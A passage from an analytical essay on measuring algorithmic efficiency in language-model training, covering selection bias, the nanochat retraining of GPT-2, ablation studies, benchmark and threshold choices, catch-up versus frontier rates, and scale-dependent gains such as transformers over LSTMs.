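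Whitfill's formula also counts against the ninefold correction, because selection would distort both β and the date coefficient, while the correction changes only β. Turning a true β of 0.37 into 0.04 would require an r of about −0.89. If datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, as his simulation results imply, selection that strong would have produced an apparent gain of well over 1,000-fold a year even if methods had not improved. The study's estimate for data was nearer 2.5-fold. Selection may still have biased that estimate considerably, but the gap between the exponents is poor evidence of the bias's size or even its direction.

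### Holding the recipe fixed

Estimating k from a family of models with a shared recipe reduces selection bias, because the larger models in the family have no better methods than the smaller ones. The *Rosetta Stone* paper did this with LLaMA, but all of its slopes came from one company's models, and they differed widely across the three generations.

The method also solves only half of the problem, because the analyst still obtains A by subtraction from other developers' scores. If those scores rise because developers aimed their training more closely at the benchmarks, estimated efficiency rises too. Measuring the slope within one family improves an input to the calculation, but A still comes from the capability trend.

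The developer effects in the regression by Mertens and colleagues help in a similar way, by removing any lasting advantage one company has over another. They can't remove variation among a single company's models, such as that from OpenAI's choice to train GPT-5 with less compute, and the remaining 41-fold spread in efficiency is wide enough to allow considerable selection.

### Retraining GPT-2

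Measuring A without relying on the capability trend requires training models for the purpose. One way is to reproduce an old model's performance with current methods, as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers. A recent example for language models is nanochat, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. Its contributors compete to match the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, in the shortest time.

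According to Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip per hour, that cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, for about $73. He describes this as a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure as a simple illustration of growth in A, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. If they had nanochat in mind, they misdescribed both what fell 700-fold and the target. The project's leaderboard, as copied in documentation hosted by Mintlify, shows that training time had fallen 55-fold by January 2026 and 61-fold by the fastest run listed, a week later. Only the cost fell by close to 700-fold. The target is a benchmark score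 called CORE, an average over 22 evaluations, rather than loss.

Neither cost nor time tells an analyst how much training compute the newer methods saved. Cost also falls when chips become cheaper for the work they do, and both fall when programmers find ways to keep the chips busier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the 600-fold reduction might break down:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware, based on an Epoch AI estimate that operations per dollar improve by 30% a year
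- 2.5-fold from optimising the software for the hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 8-fold from better data

Only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, so together they make up the efficiency multiplier:

| What is counted | Reduction, 2019–2026 | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 600× | 2.5× |
| Training time, on different hardware | 55× | 1.8× |
| Cost, with hardware prices held constant | 100× | 1.9× |
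| Training compute, through algorithms and data (A) | 40× | 1.7× |
| Training compute, through algorithms alone | 5× | 1.3× |

On this breakdown, efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.7-fold in the 2024 study and Ho's best guess of 10-fold. The total saving of about 40-fold is close to the 44-fold that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers over an earlier seven-year period. But the breakdown is a rough guess by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models, and it was meant as a check on whether a 600-fold reduction is plausible. A reliable FLOP count for the original run would make most of the guesswork unnecessary. The January 2026 run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a 40-fold saving would mean that OpenAI used about 1.7 × 10²¹.

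The comparison may overstate how much methods have improved. Contributors to nanochat adjust the model's size and training length so that the model only just passes GPT-2's score. OpenAI had no such target in 2019 and probably could have reached the same score for less, even with the methods it had.

The choice of measure may also favour the newer model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat uses FineWeb-Edu, a curated collection of educational text. This data probably helps more with the reasoning and knowledge questions in CORE than with predicting ordinary text. Even within nanochat, CORE score and loss do not always improve together. The later of two runs in February 2026 had a higher CORE score but a slightly worse loss.

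Retraining GPT-2 therefore gives an independent measurement of catch-up progress on one set of benchmarks. The January run also used more than two million times less compute than a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so it is weak evidence about how efficient the largest models have become.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Ablation experiments also measure efficiency without using the capability trend. Researchers replace one component of a modern recipe with its older equivalent, retrain the model, and work out how much extra compute it needs to reach the same loss. Because everything else stays the same, they can attribute the saving to the newer component.

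In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and Fogelson (2025) tested important innovations introduced between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold. The 2024 study's trend implies 22,000-fold over the same period. Either the trend greatly overstates progress or some innovations save much more compute at larger scales, and they found evidence for the latter.

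Many well-known algorithmic changes save very little compute. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarises the results, five of these changes, including rotary encoding (a way of representing word positions) and better ways of splitting text into tokens, together reduced the compute needed by less than 1.5-fold. Mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, reduced it by about 2-fold.

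These measurements come from even smaller training runs than nanochat's. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even the largest used about 40 times less compute than the January nanochat run. The researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³ FLOP. Ho gathered from the paper's lead author that the project had little compute. The experiments measured loss, relied on an existing estimate for improvements in data, and did not cover post-training.

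Larger experiments would be more informative, but their cost rises quickly. Researchers could train a 2019 recipe and a 2026 recipe at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. The slope within each recipe would give k, the horizontal gap between the recipes would give A, and any change in the gap would show whether A depends on scale. At nanochat's price per operation, all six runs would cost less than $4,000, but a single run at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million. Measuring A at that scale would require spending that much on an outdated recipe, which no company has a commercial reason to do.

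### Randomised budgets and instruments

The six-run experiment avoids selection bias because both recipes get the same budgets. Whitfill proposes a more general version, in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. For example, a developer could draw lots to decide which promising methods to try in larger runs. A method's quality would then not affect how much compute it receives, so an ordinary regression could recover k.

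Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would show how much faster A grows when researchers have more of either, but not how much of the past gain in capability came from A. The results would help forecasters predict what happens if compute becomes scarce. To reduce the expense, they suggest substituting AI labour for human researchers. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although the answers would only be opinions.

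Whitfill also suggests finding an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use but not the quality of their methods. A late delivery of chips might qualify. If a company had to shrink a training run at the last minute, for reasons unrelated to its algorithms, the resulting loss of capability would show how much compute contributes. Whitfill does not name a specific instrument or test one.

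Good instruments may be hard to find, because a shortage of compute can change the methods developers use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers under a long-term compute constraint might develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs. An export ban lasting several years would therefore be a poor instrument. A short delay would be better if it came after the developer had settled on its training methods, but such delays are rare and outsiders seldom learn how much compute the developer lost. Even with a good instrument, the estimate would still use capability scores, so it would correct k without measuring A separately.

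### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share without running new experiments, including newer training-compute figures and the compute used for post-training. These data would remove much of the error in F. They would not solve the selection problem, because developers would still have chosen each model's compute with their own methods in mind.

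The post-training figures would fill a gap because neither the nanochat comparison nor the ablations measure progress at that stage. The existing evidence on post-training is mostly piecemeal. Ho's list of estimates for Epoch AI includes a roughly 10-fold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. It also includes a figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which calls the figure informal and gives no reasoning for it. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies have mostly not published scaling laws for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers.

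They also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Such estimates would be more valuable than compute figures alone, because they could come from controlled comparisons at scales academic researchers can't afford. Companies probably have some of this information already. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often around 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and very occasionally 10-fold.

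Outsiders could combine such figures with data on training compute only if companies said exactly what they had measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, problems connecting them reduce that share to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might reasonably call their work a 1.5-fold compute multiplier. But F counts the operations the chips actually perform, so it already includes this improvement. An analyst who also included the improvement in A would count it twice.

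## How the estimate depends on the benchmark and the performance level chosen

The efficiency multiplier compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same capability, so it depends on which capability the researcher chooses, even in a perfectly controlled experiment. The researcher might choose a score of 60% or 90% on a test of common sense, mathematics or software engineering. Each choice gives its own multiplier, and these can differ as much as estimates from different statistical methods.

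### Easy and hard thresholds

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) is the best-known demonstration, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It studied about a hundred models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. For each of five accuracy levels, it estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach that level halves. The last column of the table converts the paper's halving times into yearly growth.

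| Accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time (months) | Growth of A per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

For comparison, AlexNet scored about 63%, and recent top models without extra training data scored about 87%.

The slowest halving time is roughly ten times the fastest, and nearly all of that spread comes from the step between the 84% and 88% performance levels, where the halving time falls by a factor of eight. It falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%.

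An early method can reach an easy threshold with moderately more compute, so much of the progress is attributed to scaling and better algorithms seem to contribute little. The same method might need vastly more compute to reach a hard threshold, or might fail at any scale, and almost all of the progress then seems to come from better algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for accuracy helps to show why the jump is so sudden. It multiplies a term for effective compute by a term for effective data, and both terms lie between 0 and 1. The data term therefore sets a ceiling, M, on the accuracy that compute can buy. The compute needed to reach a threshold T is proportional to

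(T / (M − T))^(1/0.154)

where 0.154 is their estimate of how strongly the logarithm of compute affects its term. Suppose, with invented ceilings, that a better method raises M from 89% to 90%. Reaching 60% accuracy then takes 1.25 times less compute, while reaching 88% takes 90 times less. If the ceiling had started at 87%, no amount of compute would have reached 88%, and the saving would be infinite.

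Their headline result, a halving time of about nine months, comes from fitting this equation to all the models at once. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho points out that this in effect averages over thresholds. But the analyst then needs more data and has to assume a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu found a shorter halving time and attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy threshold. This is doubtful, because the halving time in their own table is still under eight months near that accuracy. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of models or Hernandez and Brown's retraining of theirs.

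### Loss, test scores and time horizons

The multiplier is a horizontal distance on the graph of capability against compute, so stretching or bending the vertical axis doesn't change it. If models that tie on one measure always tie on another, and vice versa, the two measures give the same multiplier, whatever their units. The multipliers differ when a new method helps more on one measure than on the other.

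*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, contains two small examples. The experimenters trained models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

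At the largest budget, the NeoX recipe scored worse on OLMES than the older GPT-2 recipe, so its multiplier was below 1. But NeoX had a better loss on text held back from training, which puts its multiplier above 1 by that measure. Noise in the OLMES scores may explain the reversal.

The other example is The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. It did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which contains only web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The experimenters suspect that little of The Pile's specialised material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. They expect that a coding test would have produced very different numbers, and it could easily have favoured The Pile.

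A single benchmark can even make efficiency appear to fall over time. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three model families on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. That figure is rough because the comment doesn't give a source for its graph. A reply suggests that the difference may be due to Gopher's training data, which contained about 20 times as much text from books.

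Prediction loss is convenient for experiments because it is sensitive to small improvements and doesn't require choosing a pass mark. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* added algorithmic improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and worked out how much extra compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss on OpenWebText without them. This method is of little use for judging innovations designed for something other than predicting web pages.

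Reasoning training is the obvious example of a gain that depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times as much initial training compute to match the scores of o1, an early reasoning model, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on two mathematics benchmarks. Measured by loss on web pages, the same training might be worth no extra compute, because nobody designed it to reduce that loss.

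Combined indices such as ECI reduce the influence of any one test, but the multiplier still depends on which tests they include. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper behind ECI, Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

Their index fits some developers' models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. An analyst who measured efficiency by coding would therefore tend to rate Anthropic's methods more highly than one who used image tasks.

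The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons, which put more weight on long tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was only 0.62, and using SWE-bench Verified was worse than using no predictor.

Their fitted relation is

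time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

If every model lay exactly on this curve, the index and the time horizon would give identical multipliers. But if a developer trained a model to persist with long software tasks, its time horizon might double while its index score C stayed the same. With the paper's average compute slope of 0.168, the slope for the logarithm of the time horizon is 3.69 × 0.168 ≈ 0.62, so the doubling is equivalent to using exp(ln 2/0.62) ≈ 3 times as much compute. An analyst who used the index would record no gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* avoids this problem by tracking ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index separately.

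### Abilities the old method never reaches

For some innovations, no finite amount of extra compute would have let the old method match the new one. A language model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, however much text its developer trains it on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists image handling, tool use and training on human feedback as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

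Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a less clear-cut case. Early transformers could in principle process very long documents, but their memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. In his essay on definitions, Ho observes that loss fell fairly steadily, while context length grew slowly until around 2022 and then increased dramatically after a technique called FlashAttention appeared. An analyst who tracked only loss would have missed this change.

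The fixed-slope method hides such cases because it assumes that scores rise linearly with log compute, without limit. If a new ability adds 10 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, the formula gives a multiplier of exp(10/6.5), or 4.7. The result is the same whether the old method could have gained those points with 4.7 times the compute or could never have gained them. In the second case, the multiplier still reflects a rise in capability, but it doesn't correspond to any amount of compute that would have let the old method match it.

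### Better data and training for the test

The residual also includes the effects of changes developers make to their training data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters should separate compute, algorithms and data, because data accounts for much of what they call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks a developer would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3 using the kind of data Llama 2 was trained on, even with an unlimited supply of it.

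Millidge attributes Qwen3's advantage over Llama 2 to its training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to what benchmarks test. It includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and he suspects it retains far more information about internet spam and obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, the multiplier for Qwen3's data could be below 1 when measured by loss on unfiltered web text.

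Millidge presents no detailed measurements and describes his case as "theoretically just vibes". He proposes testing it by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, with compute held fixed. The experiment on Patel's website is similar, though it starts from 2019. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and the newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

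When the experimenters changed the data and the model together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains from data and model would give 44-fold, so some of the benefit seems to overlap. However, at a slightly smaller budget, they found that separate effects of data and model explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The result supports Millidge's view of which matters more, at least for small models and easy questions. It provides less evidence about his explanation, because most of the collections were different selections from the same web archive, and the experiment left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts. He thinks developers have aimed these two kinds of data most closely at benchmarks.

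Better data raises the estimated multiplier because F measures only the number of operations, not what the model learns from them. This is a gain in efficiency, but it may not continue at the same pace. Filtering the existing web can improve data only up to a point, after which developers have to generate or buy more. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two large data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. A forecaster who extends the past trend in A assumes that spending on data will keep pace.

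Training aimed narrowly at a benchmark also raises the estimate, though users may see little of the improvement. Suppose practice on similar questions adds 3 points to a model's ECI score without making the model more useful in general. With a slope of 6.5, an analyst would count those points as a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency that didn't happen. If efficiency really tripled that year, the analyst would report a 4.8-fold gain. Test questions that leak into the training text have the same effect.

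Nobody knows how large this bias is. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that it should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. He notes that two earlier forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, lowered their estimates for this reason.

### Distillation, post-training and longer answers

Distillation makes efficiency growth look faster when analysts count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Training BERT and then distilling it into DistilBERT took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Whether to count the larger model's compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A developer who already has a larger model can leave out the compute used to train it, but one trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to distill. Ho sees some chance, though, that OpenAI partly distilled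 its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, so distillation may also affect frontier estimates.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models from its main estimate because it aims to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Excluding all of them is hard because developers often don't disclose how they made their training data. Adding the excluded models back gave similar results, which suggests either that distillation matters less than the DistilBERT example implies or that the main estimate already included some distilled models.

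Post-training can bias the estimate in either direction. A loss measured before post-training misses its benefits, so the estimate understates total progress. Benchmark scores include those benefits, but the usual compute figures leave out the compute used for post-training, so the estimate is too high. If post-training compute stayed a fixed percentage of initial training compute, the omission would not affect the estimated growth rate. But if it rose from 10% to 60%, the growth factor for total compute would be 1.45 times that for initial training compute alone, and the analyst would attribute the difference to efficiency.

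Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which raises their scores without adding to F. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with the later Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scores higher and needed one-eleventh as much training compute. The older model generated about 8.5 million output tokens to complete a set of benchmarks, and the newer one generated about 60 million to complete the same set. Scher estimates that this cost $3.40 for the older model and $38 for the newer one.

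Whether a difference in running costs matters depends on what a forecaster is worried about. Scher argues that the cost of answering is fairly small compared with the budgets of many malicious actors, and cites a study in which AI systems produced working software exploits for about $24 each. For ordinary commercial work, a tenfold difference could decide whether anyone uses the model.

Forecasters interested in commercial use can measure running costs directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. This measure includes the extra cost of longer answers, but it also reflects hardware prices and competition between suppliers, so it can't replace an estimate of training efficiency.

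### Catch-up and frontier progress

The dispute over Scher's estimate involves all these choices. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, published the estimate in December 2025. Scher gave two headline rates, a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 60-fold (more exactly, 57-fold). Both come from the same dozen fitted lines, one for each index score. For the average, Scher averaged the logarithms of the rates, with subjective weights that favour scores reached by many record-setting models.

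The average depends heavily on the 30,000-fold outlier at an index score of 45. If that line is left out and the other weights are kept, the average falls to about 25-fold, not far above Scher's overall guess of 20-fold.

One reader objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the starting compute figure is very high, so the next competent developer appears to have made a huge reduction. The reader suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and the other for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

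Scher replied by removing record-holders one at a time and refitting the lines. Llama 3.1-405B affected only one line and was not the most influential model on it. Removing Grok 3 had a larger effect, but the compute needed to reach a score of 45 still fell by more than three orders of magnitude a year. With both models excluded, the average estimate fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Three lines that had never included either model gave estimates of 16- to 26-fold.

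The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the fall from 57 to 44 was large given that a single model probably caused it. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a reliable compute figure, though it reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. Including o1 could have lowered the starting point and made the line less steep. The reader also thought that reasoning training and closer attention to benchmarks inflate the measured rate.

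Despite these disagreements, their predictions were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, while the reader predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. Both reductions were well above the familiar 3-fold rate, which covers only initial training.

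Catch-up progress differs from frontier progress, which is the contribution of better methods to the most capable models, including capabilities that nobody has reached before. If the lines are parallel, the two rates are equal. In practice, developers who are catching up can distil the leader's models, and they know that the goal is achievable, so they can progress faster even if frontier progress does not speed up.

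A catch-up rate can be used to estimate when a developer with a limited budget will be able to train a model as good as today's best. If a dangerous capability first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed to reach it falls 16-fold a year, a training run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP will be enough after two years. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the run will still need about 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate matters for rules that apply only to models above a fixed compute threshold.

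Forecasts of how capable the next leading models will be, or of how much they would improve if training compute stopped growing, should use a frontier rate. Using the catch-up rate instead can give absurd results. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points, 16-fold efficiency growth would add 18 points a year and 4.5-fold growth in compute would add another 10, for a total of 28. If the best score actually rises by 15 points a year, a 16-fold rate can describe the frontier only if the slope is about 3.5.

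## How the estimate depends on the scale of training

The efficiency multiplier can also depend on how much compute a developer uses, because the lines that define it are not always parallel. Some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, make capability rise faster with compute, so the gap between their line and the old one widens as training runs grow. A single old discovery of this kind can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress.

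### Lines with different slopes

Suppose an old method follows C = a₁ + k₁ ln F and a new one follows C = a₂ + k₂ ln F. To find the multiplier at a budget F, an analyst asks how much compute the old method would need to reach the new method's score:

a₁ + k₁ ln(A × F) = a₂ + k₂ ln F

ln A = (a₂ − a₁)/k₁ + (k₂/k₁ − 1) ln F

If the slopes are equal, the last term is zero and A is the same at every budget. Otherwise A is proportional to F raised to the power k₂/k₁ − 1. With slopes of 5 and 6 ECI points, that power is 0.2. If the two methods perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, A is 1.6 at 10²¹ and 10 at 10²⁵. Below 10²⁰, the new method is worse than the old one.

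Suppose developers switch to the new method once, discover nothing else, and increase training compute 4.5-fold a year. Two analysts could then get different rates of efficiency growth from the same data without any arithmetical mistake. One who subtracts the effect of compute using the old slope of 5 will find efficiency growing 1.35-fold a year for as long as compute keeps growing, while one who uses the new slope of 6 will find no growth.

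*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies this argument to the 2024 study that produced the familiar 3-fold rate. If the transformer's advantage over older designs was ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, the study's method would count that tenfold increase as new progress, even if nobody had improved an algorithm in between.

### What the experiments measured

The main evidence that this has happened comes from Gundlach and Fogelson. Their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, whereas the 2024 trend implied a 22,000-fold gain. The largest saving in compute, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal values before each processing step instead of after it. The Adam optimiser, which adjusts the size of each parameter's updates, saved 1.67-fold compared with a simpler predecessor. Rotary encoding saved 1.44-fold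 and a newer activation function 1.17-fold, while newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%.

These savings overlap. If the effects of four of the changes multiplied, a transformer with all four reversed would have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers compare reversing a change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may work even worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much better the modern engine is. A forecaster therefore can't calculate the growth in A by multiplying separately measured gains, such as the frequent 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei describes.

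Gundlach and Fogelson then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer, at a range of sizes on the same web text. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design, they subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their figure for the part that no amount of compute could remove. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the remaining loss against the logarithm of compute.

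The transformer's line was clearly steeper than the LSTM's. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 2017-style transformer and one with the later improvements had almost the same slope, as did transformers trained with the two optimisers.

Gundlach and Fogelson identified a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and Fogelson assumed the 2022 scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute the 2020 advice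 would waste. Their formula implies almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ and about 7 at 10²³.

The researchers combined these results with estimates for other innovations and extended them along the historical growth in training compute. By 2025, when their trend line for notable models was near 10²³ FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold. Moving from LSTMs to transformers that followed the 2020 advice contributed a factor of 846, and rebalancing towards more data contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

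For 2012 to 2023, the period the 2024 study covers, the same procedure gave a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.23-fold a year, which is about a third of the study's 22,000-fold. The researchers suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the rest. If they are right, the 2024 trend may describe fairly well how much better later models were for their compute but still be misleading about the cause, because most of the gain would have come from running larger transformers rather than from a stream of new ideas.

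### Six or seven orders of magnitude

A short calculation shows how much of the result is extrapolation. Between 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gap grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold while compute grew 30-fold:

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

So A grows roughly as F to the power of 0.42. From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, compute grows by a factor of 10⁸, and

6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

Doubling this to allow for mixture-of-experts gives 28,000, reasonably close to the published 21,400. But a small change in the second measurement would change the result a lot. If the gap at 3 × 10¹⁶ had been 20-fold instead of 26-fold, the result at 10²³ would be about 3,300, and a 33-fold gap would make it nearly 50,000.

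The second measurement may not be a direct comparison either. A 26-fold gap at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷, but Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷. The 26-fold figure therefore seems to depend on extending the LSTM's fitted line beyond its largest training run, which was itself six or seven orders of magnitude below 10²³.

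A revised version of Gundlach and Fogelson's paper gives new fits. The measured gap at the smaller scale rises to 7.9-fold, but the total gain by 2023 falls to 3,360-fold, about half the earlier figure. The loss that compute can remove now falls as F^−0.093 for the modern transformer and F^−0.067 for the LSTM. The gap therefore grows roughly as F^0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39), nearly the same rate as before.

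The researchers also tested how the total depends on the difference between those two exponents. Changing the difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the predicted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Letting those losses change too widens the range to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold, but this test is less sensible because it contradicts the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the claim that a few such changes dominate is more secure than any estimate of the total.

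The slopes themselves could be wrong if the researchers tuned one design better than the other. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that equals the gain from using about 8 times as much compute, which is roughly the whole measured gap between the designs at that scale. The researchers kept this change, but another improvement that helped only larger LSTMs would bring the two slopes closer together.

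The existing runs took three days in total on eight V100 chips, so extending the experiment would take little compute. Training an LSTM with 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP would improve the estimate of the slope much more than further analysis of those runs. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the thousands-fold gains are still projections.

### The choice of reference method

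Choosing a different reference method changes the units of effective compute. It also changes the growth rate if the lines have different slopes, but not if they are parallel.

The basic problem, which Ho raises in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, is that progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured in two ways. One can ask how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models, or how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match 2020 models. People often treat the two answers as interchangeable, but Ho notes that there is little experimental evidence about how much they differ.

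The LSTM results suggest that the estimate can vary greatly depending on which model's performance is matched. Suppose that the best old model is an LSTM trained on 10¹⁸ FLOP and the best new one is a transformer trained on 10²³. If the transformer's advantage grows as its training compute to the power 0.42, an LSTM would need 14,000 times as much compute to match the new transformer. But a transformer could match the old LSTM with about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, only 28 times less than the LSTM used. The factor is larger in the first comparison because the lines for the two architectures are farther apart at higher levels of performance.

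Effective compute is defined by how much more compute an older algorithm would need to match a newer model, while a catch-up experiment measures how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older model. Hernandez and Brown based their effective-compute figure on a 25-fold saving at AlexNet's level of performance, which is valid only if the saving is the same at every scale. If better image classifiers also improved faster with added compute, the saving would grow with scale, which is another reason to think that 25 was too low.

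Gundlach and Fogelson imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but for the same models it stays at 2-fold when the baseline is the same transformer without mixture-of-experts, which they assume needs twice the compute at any scale.

The LSTM figure is accurate as a description, since an effective-compute total based on LSTMs would predict the transformers' losses well if the analyst also used the LSTM's slope. But as training runs grow, the comparison becomes less relevant to the choices developers face. At 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs in early 2025, the 0.42 power implies that an LSTM would need about 240,000 times as much compute as a transformer, an option no developer was considering. An analyst who treats the 63% as a rate of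 discovery would also expect it to continue after compute stopped growing, when by construction it would fall to zero.

### If training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this last point with two simple models. They let capability be proportional to effective compute instead of its logarithm, which keeps the formulas short. The usual model is then

C = A × F

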